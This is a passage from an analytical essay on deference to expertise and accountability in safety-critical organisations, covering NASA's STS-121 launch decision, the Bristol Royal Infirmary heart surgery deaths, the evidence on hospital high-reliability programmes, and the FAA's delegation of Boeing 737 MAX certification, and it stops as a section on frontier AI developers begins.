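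The chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against launching STS-121, as did Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief who had deferred to management three years earlier. They crossed out the words of agreement on the official certificate and wrote in their objections by hand. A propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

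The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly and explained why at a press conference, which SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records. He had two main arguments:

- The ramps had not caused the loss of a shuttle in 114 flights, so he did not believe that they would probably do so in the next 16.
- Even if foam damaged Discovery, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue shuttle arrived. He was risking the vehicle and the programme, which had to finish the station before the shuttles retired in 2010.

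His argument from the flight record is weak and resembles the one Ham had called lousy. If the ramps destroyed a shuttle on 2.6 per cent of flights, NASA would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of completing 114 flights without such a loss (0.974^114). At that rate, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 16 more flights would be about a third. The argument from the refuge is much stronger, and both dissenters accepted it. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said they believed the crew could return safely.

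Griffin said bluntly that "advisors advise" and the administrator has to decide. He described his chief engineer and safety chief as sources of advice, a weaker role than the Board had proposed. An authority with the sole power to grant waivers would have had a veto, at least until the administrator openly overrode it.

Still, an open override like this probably preserves accountability better than automatic deference would have. If Griffin had simply followed the two objections, an engineer and a safety officer would in effect have decided whether finishing the space station was worth risking an orbiter, a question their expertise does not settle. His decision would be much harder to defend if they had told him that the crew was likely to die.

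The dissenters also helped make someone accountable for the decision. O'Connor said he voted no partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Hale, by then the shuttle programme manager, considered the risk too great to accept on his own. If Discovery had been lost, Congress would have known who chose to fly, what his experts had told him and why he did so. After the loss of Columbia, investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and could still say only what had "likely occurred" in the 90 minutes before NASA withdrew its request for images.

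A weakness of the arrangement was that each side could have shifted blame after a disaster. Both men voted against the launch but then wrote that they did not intend to appeal, so they could have pointed to their votes and Griffin to the lack of an appeal. Explaining a decision also does not make it a good one. An administrator who overruled the safety chief before every flight, and gave reasons each time, would be fully accountable but would probably still lose a shuttle eventually.

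Discovery flew in July 2006 and returned safely. This is very weak evidence about who was right, because even at a loss rate of 2.6 per cent, a flight would avoid such a loss 97 times in 100.

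## Hospitals, from the Bristol heart surgery deaths to reliability programmes

Managers at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, a large hospital in the west of England, left children's heart surgery to the surgeons for years, while babies died after open-heart operations at about twice the rate at other English centres. This was nearly the opposite of the mistake NASA's managers made before the loss of Columbia, when they paid too little attention to their engineers.

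A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy, a law professor, took written evidence from 577 witnesses, 238 of them parents. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001), between 30 and 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. The figure is the difference between two totals, so nobody can say which children would have lived elsewhere.

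Kennedy's panel described the staff as dedicated and well-motivated, and the great majority of the children they operated on survived. But the surgeons also treated adults, the children's heart specialists worked at another hospital up a steep hill, and nobody was clearly in charge of the intensive care unit, which adults and children shared.

### The warnings

In 1984 Bristol became one of the centres that the government funded to operate on the hearts of children under one. Two years later Andrew Henderson, a professor in Wales, wrote that people regarded its surgery as "at the bottom of the UK league for quality". Norman Halliday, the medical secretary of the group that advised on this funding, did not pursue the complaint, which came without evidence at a time when Wales wanted a heart centre of its own. In 1992 Halliday received figures on Bristol's death rates and set those aside too.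 He later explained that figures in isolation were of little value unless somebody told him there was a problem.

The doctors at Bristol had figures too. They put them in annual reports that circulated inside the hospital, but nobody had a duty to act on them. The BRI Inquiry collected these death rates for children under one:

| Period | Bristol | UK figure available for comparison |
|---|---|---|
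| 1984–86 | 26.5% | 21.8% (1984) |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (1984–87) |
| 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (1990) |

The doctors took comfort from the 1990 figures, which turned out to be an exception. They also had a reasonable excuse for not reacting to any single year, because the numbers were small. If a unit operates on 40 babies a year and the national death rate is 20 per cent, it should expect eight deaths, but even an average unit would have twelve or more in about one year out of eleven. Twelve deaths a year for four years would be much harder to put down to bad luck, because an average unit would do that badly in less than one in 500 such periods. The Bristol doctors did add up several years for this reason, and by 1989 the totals showed consistently poor results.

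Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the hospital in 1988. He noticed that operations took longer, and children spent longer on the heart-lung machine, than at the London hospital where he had worked. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, who was about to become chief executive, that mortality among children under one was "one of the highest in the country". But the letter was mainly about the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, and Roylance replied only about that. Bolsin remembered that James Wisheart, the senior heart surgeon, summoned him and rebuked him for the letter. Wisheart told the Inquiry that this meeting never happened. The following year Bolsin drafted minutes that mentioned a problem with mortality, and a fellow anaesthetist told him not to keep minutes again.

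Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, then began to tabulate the results of 233 children's operations. Over the next few years Bolsin took his concerns to professors, other surgeons, managers and the Department of Health. He did not show his data to Wisheart or to Janardan Dhasmana, the other surgeon who operated on children, though several colleagues advised him to. He was in awe of Wisheart and thought he might lose access to the records. The BRI Inquiry found his data broadly accurate, although he had misclassified four deaths, and concluded that he was right to persist. It also thought he should have approached Dhasmana, who was much more willing to admit his own shortcomings.

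By 1994 many people in the hospital knew about the dispute but still could not discuss it. At a meeting in January another anaesthetist, Stephen Pryn, questioned Wisheart's figures using his own rough notes. Wisheart and a cardiologist told him his data must be rubbish. In April the head of anaesthesia, Chris Monk, arranged a dinner so that Wisheart, Bolsin and the professor of heart surgery could talk frankly. Monk asked whether anyone had concerns, nobody answered, and the conversation turned to football. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children. In a taxi in July, Bolsin gave an envelope of data to Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health. Doyle wrote to the hospital asking for reassurance but filed the data without looking at it.

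In January 1995 Dhasmana was due to perform an arterial switch on eighteen-month-old Joshua Loveday. The operation reconnects the heart's two main arteries when they are the wrong way round. Nine doctors met the day before to decide whether to go ahead, and agreed to consider only clinical factors. They found no clinical reason to stop, because Dhasmana's results with children of this age were acceptable. Bolsin dissented on other grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an outside review of the whole service, but kept quiet to avoid putting more pressure on Dhasmana. The Inquiry had little doubt that the doctors would have called off the operation if he had told them. Nobody told Joshua's parents about the meeting, and Joshua died after the surgery.

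Roylance then set up the outside review and asked Wisheart to organise it.

### How a public claim of competence can block learning

In *Hospitals as cultures of entrapment* (2003), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe tried to explain why the surgery went on for so long. They argued that people get locked into a course of action, justify it, and then look for signs that they were right. This is most likely when they chose the action freely, cannot easily reverse it, and did it in public. Doctors who have publicly vouched for their own competence need an explanation of bad results that is consistent with that claim, and once they have one, they have little reason to look for their own mistakes.

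In 1987, after BBC Wales broadcast a programme calling Bristol's heart surgery a second-class service, Wisheart, Dhasmana and two cardiologists wrote to the BBC to dispute it. They also wrote to a committee chair at the Royal College of Physicians, complaining of "a campaign of vilification" and describing their results as "at least equal to those achieved by other paediatric units". Bristol's death rate for children under one was 26.5 per cent, against a national figure of 21.8 per cent. One of the cardiologists later conceded that the statement was "a partial overstatement".

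It was a small overstatement at the time, and the BRI Inquiry later judged that, with so few operations, nothing more than watching the results was immediately needed in 1987. But as the gap widened, the doctors kept to the same defence, that Bristol's patients were more seriously ill than other hospitals' patients. This was hard to refute case by case, because every child who died was seriously ill. The Inquiry's statisticians tested it on the totals and found that it could not account for the difference. Alan Bryan, another heart surgeon at Bristol, told the Inquiry that a surgeon with poor results can either conclude that something needs fixing or blame the patients. He thought the hospital had a culture of blaming the patients.

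Dhasmana's case counts against Weick and Sutcliffe's explanation. He signed the same letters as Wisheart, but in 1992 he stopped performing the switch operation on newborn babies after five had died. He trained with a surgeon in Birmingham, returned for more training the next year, and then gave up the operation for good because he still could not get it right. So a public commitment does not always prevent learning. Dhasmana may have found it easier to admit failure in one new procedure than Wisheart did in the service he had led for years. Wisheart also had more to defend, since he was the hospital's medical director as well as its senior heart surgeon.

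### Rank and knowledge

Roylance's policy was to leave clinical matters to clinicians. In July 1994 Monk brought him a letter in which the anaesthetists called the death rate for the switch operation in newborns unacceptably high and asked for a review. According to Monk, Roylance replied that this was a clinical issue for clinicians to resolve. Roylance did not remember the conversation, but the BRI Inquiry concluded that he had refused to read the letter.

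His policy sounds like deference to expertise. A chief executive should not tell a surgeon how to repair a heart, even if, like Roylance, he is a doctor himself. But Monk was asking whether too many children were dying. Answering that requires a fair comparison with other hospitals, and being good at heart surgery does not make someone the best judge of it. Finding the cause also required knowing what happened to the children outside the operating theatre. When the Inquiry's experts later reviewed the medical records, they found that the main problems were in how the hospital organised care, especially intensive care, and they did not find major problems with surgical technique. In intensive care, nurses and anaesthetists saw things that a surgeon busy in the theatre could miss.

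Deferring to rank within a profession therefore differs from deferring to demonstrated knowledge of a problem. Rank comes from seniority and reputation, and people tend to defer to a senior person on everything in their field, including the quality of that person's own work. Demonstrated knowledge covers only what someone has shown they understand, and anyone with better evidence can challenge it. The two are easy to confuse in a hospital because the senior surgeon usually is an expert. Wisheart knew far more about heart surgery than the managers did, so they could reasonably have believed they were deferring to knowledge.

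One way to tell them apart is to ask who could show the expert to be wrong. At Bristol, it was almost impossible for anyone to do so. Roylance relied on Wisheart for advice about Wisheart's own unit, and sometimes had him draft the replies to complaints about it. The board, in turn, relied on Roylance. Under the health service's official procedure, concerns about a doctor went to three senior colleagues, known as the "Three Wise Men", and Wisheart at one time held two of the three posts from which they were drawn. Officers on the carriers kept watching after they handed over decisions and could take them back, but Roylance had no independent way of learning that he needed to take back the decision he had handed over.

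Nurses at Bristol had even less influence than the anaesthetists, whereas nurses in the Baltimore trauma unit could tell a junior doctor to stop. Two senior theatre nurses at Bristol, Kay Armstrong and Mona Herborn, felt they could protest only by staying away when a switch operation was due. Another nurse, Fiona Thomas, felt able to describe the disorganisation in intensive care only when outside reviewers arrived.

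### Who answered for Bristol

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, struck Wisheart and Roylance off the medical register and barred Dhasmana from operating on children's hearts for three years. It could discipline Roylance only because he was a doctor as well as a manager. A chief executive who wasn't a doctor could have done the same things without risking a professional licence. The BRI Inquiry criticised Roylance as a manager but disagreed with the ruling that his medical qualification made him responsible for the patients.

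It also criticised four other people inside the hospital and three outside it, including Halliday and Doyle. But it put most of the blame on the hospital's organisation and on the National Health Service as a whole. Nobody outside the hospital had the job of checking results. The group that funded the surgery thought the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were checking them, while the Royal College thought the funding group or the hospital was. This is a version of the problem of many hands in which everyone leaves the job to somebody else.

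Safety researchers often prefer to study systems rather than blame individuals, and the Inquiry mostly took this approach. It still judged individuals by what they knew at the time. It did not blame the surgeons for lacking the analysis that its statisticians later produced, but it strongly criticised Wisheart for misleading the board. This seems fair, because a system cannot correct itself if the people running it can mislead each other without consequences.

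### Giving nurses the power to stop

Hospitals began deliberately adopting high-reliability principles around 2000, at first mainly in the United States. In a well-known project in Michigan's intensive care units, reported in 2006, doctors inserting a catheter into a large vein had to follow a short checklist to prevent infection. Much like the deckhand, a nurse could stop the procedure if the doctor skipped a step, unless it was an emergency.

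The rule works well for this kind of task because a nurse only has to notice that the doctor has skipped an item on a list they both accept. It would have been much less useful at Bristol, where the danger was visible in several years of results rather than in one wrong movement during an operation. A nurse who halted a switch operation could also have killed the child. Suspending the whole service required a different power, which nobody at Bristol used until 1995.

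Infections fell sharply in Michigan, but the units introduced the checklist, training, regular feedback and the stop rule together, so nobody can tell how much the stop rule contributed. When hospitals in England later ran a similar programme in stages, infections fell both in units that had joined and in units still waiting to join. Some of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without the programme, perhaps because hospitals everywhere were already trying to reduce infections. Without a comparison group, researchers would have attributed all of the improvement to the programme.

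### Safer wards and safer hospitals

Much of the favourable evidence on the principles themselves comes from surveys of nurses. Researchers ask nurses how closely behaviour on their ward matches what Weick and Sutcliffe described, then compare the answers with the ward's record of errors. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) reviews this work for a US government agency. In a 2007 study, Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe linked the principles to fewer reported medication errors. The link was stronger on wards that made wide use of care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a given condition. This suggests that standard procedures and attention to the unexpected can support each other.

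A larger study by Vogus and Dawn Iacobucci, published in 2016, surveyed 1,685 nurses. Wards that scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of high-reliability behaviour had 25 per cent fewer medication errors and 37 per cent fewer patient falls. These are large differences, but the study compared different wards at a single point in time. A ward with enough staff and a good manager may have both higher scores and fewer falls, even if the principles have no effect.

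Errors are also recorded only if somebody reports them. Wards that take safety seriously probably report more of their errors, which would make them look worse than they are. This bias works against Vogus's finding and so makes it somewhat more convincing. It is a much bigger problem for studies that treat the number of reports as a measure of success.

Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for all studies since 2016 that connected high-reliability programmes or practices with safety. Of 3,305 results, eleven met their criteria. They conclude that high-reliability principles have a positive effect, but they did not grade the studies' quality, and the better-controlled studies support that conclusion less than the others do.

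The most impressive fall in harm was in a network of 32 American children's hospitals, which trained staff in the principles and shared methods for preventing common complications. From 2012 to 2015, serious safety events fell by 32 per cent, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. A hospital with 200 occupied beds would go from five or six such events a year to about four. Eight of the nine complications the network tracked also became less common, by 9 to 71 per cent. However, this was a before-and-after study with no comparison hospitals, and the English infection results show how misleading such studies can be.

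A later study of the same network, *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021), compared hospitals' ratings of their own progress towards high reliability with an index of serious harm. It found no association between harm and either the overall score or the leadership score. Hospitals with better safety culture scores did have less harm. However, the study included only 25 of the 95 hospitals invited and tested several scores, so the one positive result could be due to chance.

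The ratings may not mean much. In an earlier survey of 46 hospitals in the network, which Vogus and colleagues also describe, 80 per cent said they were "approaching" high reliability and none placed itself at the beginning. Yet few said safety was their chief executive's top priority. Hospital leaders may be too optimistic. In a Canadian survey of 136 hospital leaders, one of the eleven studies that Morales and colleagues reviewed, medical and nursing leaders were more likely than board members and administrators to see problems with safety. The board at Bristol would have fitted this pattern, since it heard of excellent results while the anaesthetists were counting deaths.

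### The Veterans Affairs hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, has made one of the largest attempts to apply the principles, starting with a three-year pilot at the Truman medical centre in Missouri in 2016. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) lists ten components, including daily walks around the hospital by its leaders, team training, simulations, a monthly safety forum and training in how to respond fairly to mistakes. None of the ten is a rule about who decides when a junior person knows more than a senior one, although team training may well encourage people to speak up.

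At Truman, reports of events that did little or no lasting harm rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm fell from 104 to 42. Both figures depend on what staff chose to report and how they classified it. An evaluator who counts a rise in reports as more honest reporting and a fall as better safety will find success almost whatever happens. The number of events that caused death or permanent injury is harder to reinterpret, and it did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues say in their discussion that serious events fell at Truman, but their results table shows no such fall.

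The VA then extended the programme to the rest of its hospitals, starting with 18. *Implementation of a high-reliability organization framework* (Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues, 2024) compared these 18 with 121 others, using staff surveys and safety reports from 2019 to 2023. This is a much better design than a simple before-and-after study, though the VA did not choose the first 18 at random. Staff scores for teamwork rose by 4.87 points in the first group and 4.41 in the others, so joining early accounted for little of the rise. The difference was larger for openness about errors, where scores rose by 4.95 points in the first group and 3.25 in the others. Staff in the first group also reported more safety events.

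The results for actual harm were disappointing. Events that caused harm short of death or permanent injury rose slightly in the first group and fell in the others. Morales and colleagues suggest that staff had become better at detecting and reporting these events, which is plausible. The groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events. Such events are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no good evidence of one.

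*Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation* (2025) covered 124 VA facilities and found no significant link between the high-reliability programme and injuries that staff suffered while lifting and moving patients.

Britain had an earlier, similar experience with the Safer Patients Initiative, a broad programme to make hospitals safer. It began in four hospitals, which independent evaluators compared with 18 others. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, a systematic review, reports that only one of eleven changes in the staff survey favoured the four hospitals. With eleven measures, one favourable result could easily occur by chance.

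Together, these studies make it fairly likely that reliability programmes improve how staff talk about safety and how much they report. That has some value, given that a colleague at Bristol told Bolsin to stop taking minutes. The evidence that the programmes prevent deaths and serious injuries is much weaker, and it comes mostly from hospitals studied without a comparison group.

### Does deference itself help?

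None of the eleven studies in the 2026 review isolates deference to expertise from the other four principles. The nursing surveys combine the principles into one score, and the hospital programmes introduce them together, along with training and new procedures that might work on their own. If a programme succeeds, deference may have helped, had no effect, or done harm that the other parts outweighed.

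Deference to expertise may also be the part that hospitals adopt least. In another study that Vogus and colleagues summarise, researchers interviewed staff at a Canadian children's hospital. Most could point to measures that put preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations into practice, but commitment to resilience and deference to expertise were applied less. The hospital had often aimed its programme at nurses, and the results were piecemeal because of the existing hierarchy, in which training nurses to speak up is of limited use unless senior doctors are also trained to listen.

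Hospitals could test this directly by giving all their wards the same checklists and training, then adding one more rule in a randomly chosen half, for example that any two nurses or junior doctors can require a second consultant to review a decision. Researchers could count deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to report them. They would also need to count the delays and unnecessary reviews the rule caused.

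## The Boeing 737 MAX and a regulator that relied on the maker's experts

At Bristol, each outside body thought another was checking the surgeons' results. The Boeing 737 MAX did have an official checker, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA had handed most of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

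### How delegation works

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new airliner, it has to show that the design meets the safety regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate much of its share of this work. Since 2005 it has done so through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, in which a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. At the time of the MAX, these employees were called authorised representatives.

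The reasoning behind delegation is close to deference to expertise. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers because the manufacturers' engineers know their own products best. The FAA has done this for over fifty years, and has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex.

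The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's ODA organisation had about 1,500, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review (JATR) brought together specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep safety-critical or novel ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. JATR found that the items the FAA first kept and later delegated included safety documents for the software involved in both crashes.

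In air traffic control, the supervisor takes charge again when the traffic thins out, which everyone in the room can see. The FAA could also take a task back from Boeing, but it would usually need to learn first that the design had changed. JATR found it unclear how anyone chose which items to bring to the FAA office that oversaw the company.

### One piece of software

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

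In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anybody told the FAA. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share those documents.

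Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so this could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They warned in their minutes that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, pointed out in a letter that the plan also covered a presentation to the European regulator.

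Boeing's engineers had some reason not to regard MCAS as new, because a military tanker already used a version of it. JATR thought the differences between the two versions were important enough that Boeing should have highlighted MCAS to the FAA as new.

In March 2016 Boeing made its largest change to MCAS. It had designed the software for tight turns at high speed, but flight tests led it to extend MCAS to low speeds and let the software move the stabiliser further. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

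Teal later told the House committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, although he did not formally supervise any of them. The FAA was therefore deferring to a company whose chief engineer had deferred to others without learning these facts.

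Some people at Boeing saw the danger. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope with MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted these concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

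Boeing's safety analysis should have caught the problem too. JATR found no documented safety analysis of versions of the software later than the one that worked only at high speed. The reason was that Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case. Boeing also assumed that several false activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would correct each in turn.

Boeing's analysis of sensor failures covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. But a catastrophic outcome matters less if it is extremely unlikely. If each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on only one flight in ten billion. A single bad sensor could wrongly trigger MCAS, so a very dangerous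 event could now happen on one flight in 100,000.

The FAA did not understand this, partly because Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents. JATR concluded that FAA staff would not have learned about the software's sensor inputs or the limits of its power from the documents they received. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

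### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They did so and landed safely in Jakarta.

This was a good example of deference to expertise, because the crew took the advice of a man who had no formal part in the flight. But the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

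The FAA issued an emergency directive on how to handle a runaway stabiliser, but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

Some critics blamed the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and photographs that supposedly showed the sensor repair were of a different aircraft. Better maintenance might have prevented the first crash, but sensors on airliners sometimes fail, and a single failure should not cause a crash.

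### Pressure on the people in the middle

In a survey that Boeing carried out in 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were concerned about what would happen if they reported such pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

The survey measured perceptions and does not show that any representative approved something they thought unsafe. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. But JATR, an international group of specialists, also found signs of undue pressure, and the FAA had already found similar signs in its own interviews with representatives.

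The rules discouraged candour even without pressure. Representatives had to try to settle difficult questions inside Boeing's ODA unit first. They could contact the FAA directly only about technical points in an agreed method of showing compliance, and they had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The House committee documented four instances in which representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests, but acknowledged that not all of them broke the rules. The Columbia board had wanted NASA to fund its technical authority separately from the shuttle programme to avoid this kind of conflict.

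FAA managers also overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing on a rudder cable on the MAX and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. More experts at the FAA would not have helped in those cases.

### The case for delegation

The FAA cannot realistically hire engineers who know Boeing's aircraft as well as Boeing's own engineers do. Even if it could, they would gradually lose touch with the design work that gave them that knowledge. Thompson identified this problem with independent overseers in general.

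Defenders also point to the safety record. In May 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, noted that US airlines had flown 90 million flights in ten years with one passenger death. JATR credits the certification process with a major role in this record.

The figures are impressive but not conclusive. They cover only US airlines, so they exclude both MAX crashes, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. Many of those flights also used aircraft designed before the ODA programme was fully in place in 2009. Two Boeing models developed under the programme, the 787 and the MAX, were both grounded. Two models are a small sample, though, and the House committee accepts that delegation did not cause all of their problems.

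JATR's position seems about right. It held that extensive delegation does not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA could therefore have delegated most of the MAX's certification without much harm if it had kept the review of MCAS for itself and understood the system.

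### Reform, and four missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law increased FAA oversight of delegated work, protected representatives who raise safety concerns and limited manufacturers' influence over them, according to Forensic Legibility's *Aircraft Type Certification Authority Failure Through Delegated Safety Analysis*. It also barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency had checked assumptions about how people would behave. That check might well have exposed the four-second assumption.

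Assumptions about how pilots will react to a failure are difficult to check independently. While the FAA was reviewing the redesigned MAX, it used a simulator to test how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel, known as a door plug, so that others could repair rivets. Somebody then put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody had recorded the removal. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA's supervision of the factory.

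The door-plug failure came from bad manufacturing rather than a bad design like MCAS. It is also a reason not to simply end delegation. In 2019 the FAA had taken back final approval of every new MAX, so its own inspectors had cleared this aircraft a little over two months before the failure. The FAA had the authority to refuse the aircraft and would have used it if the inspectors had known the bolts were missing. But the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been, and without a record of the removal the inspectors had no reason to look there.

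The FAA has since returned some of that authority. *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that, from September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors took weekly turns clearing new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft for delivery and reached similar findings. The FAA let Boeing clear all of these aircraft itself from 20 July 2026, after what *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes as an eight-month safety review.

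Taking turns was a sensible test, because it let the FAA compare Boeing's judgement with its own before relying on it. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, and two groups that inspect finished aircraft in the same way can miss the same hidden fault. The test also concerned whether Boeing had built each aircraft properly, so we can learn little from it about delegated design work such as the approval of MCAS.

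The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still lists as open two of the 14 recommendations it made in 2021 to improve design certification. One concerns the rule that lets a manufacturer certify a modified aircraft without reassessing the parts that the changes do not affect. Boeing used that rule to certify the MAX as a version of an aircraft from 1967.

### What a supervisor needs to know

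FAA staff could have found the fault in MCAS without being able to write flight-control software. They needed to know that the system relied on one sensor, that Boeing had made it more powerful since the last safety analysis, and that safety depended on pilots reacting within seconds. A competent engineer who knew this would probably have asked what would happen if the sensor was wrong, and whether anyone had timed a pilot's reaction, as Boeing had in 2012.

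A supervisor can therefore know much less than the experts overall and still supervise them. It has to know what has changed, which assumptions the design's safety depends on, and what evidence supports those assumptions. It should also hear from the experts who disagree, which the FAA did not do in 2016.

The problems with MCAS are easier to see in hindsight. The MAX's certification produced many long documents, and MCAS was a small part of them. The FAA needed enough experienced engineers to choose which assumptions to question, but some of those who dealt with Boeing were new to the work. It also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

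JATR suggested several ways to make the choice easier. Other regulators publish criteria for what a manufacturer must bring to them, based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience. JATR wanted the FAA to set such criteria and apply them throughout a project, so that an item redesigned late would go back to the regulator. It also recommended that the FAA refuse descriptions scattered across several documents, and that representatives be able to talk to FAA specialists without fear of reprisal.

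A regulator can also bring in outside experts. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts that the FAA set up for the redesign of MCAS. Such a team is much cheaper than matching Boeing's workforce, and the approach could also suit regulators that rely on AI developers for information. But it works only for problems the regulator already knows about.

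### Who answered for the MAX

- Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and the government deferred prosecution. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case at the government's request, after a further settlement.
- Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, was the only individual to face criminal charges. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.
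- Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job in December 2019. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety, without admitting or denying them.
- The FAA had to explain itself to Congress and the inspector general, which mostly judged the agency as a whole.

In Bovens's terms, the forums mainly held the organisations to account. The criminal case against Boeing was about deceiving the regulator, so no criminal court had to decide who was responsible for an aircraft that one faulty sensor could bring down. Teal had approved the redesign on his engineers' advice, and the FAA had relied on Boeing's advice when it certified the aircraft. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification complied with the regulations.

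## The proposal that AI developers should become high-reliability organisations

Since 2018, several researchers have proposed that the people who build or use AI should learn from high-reliability organisations. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare Boeing with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Boeing had been building 737s for five decades when it certified the MAX, while few frontier AI developers have existed for much more than a decade. They add that AI systems are harder to understand than anything NASA or Boeing managed.

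### From the users of AI to its builders

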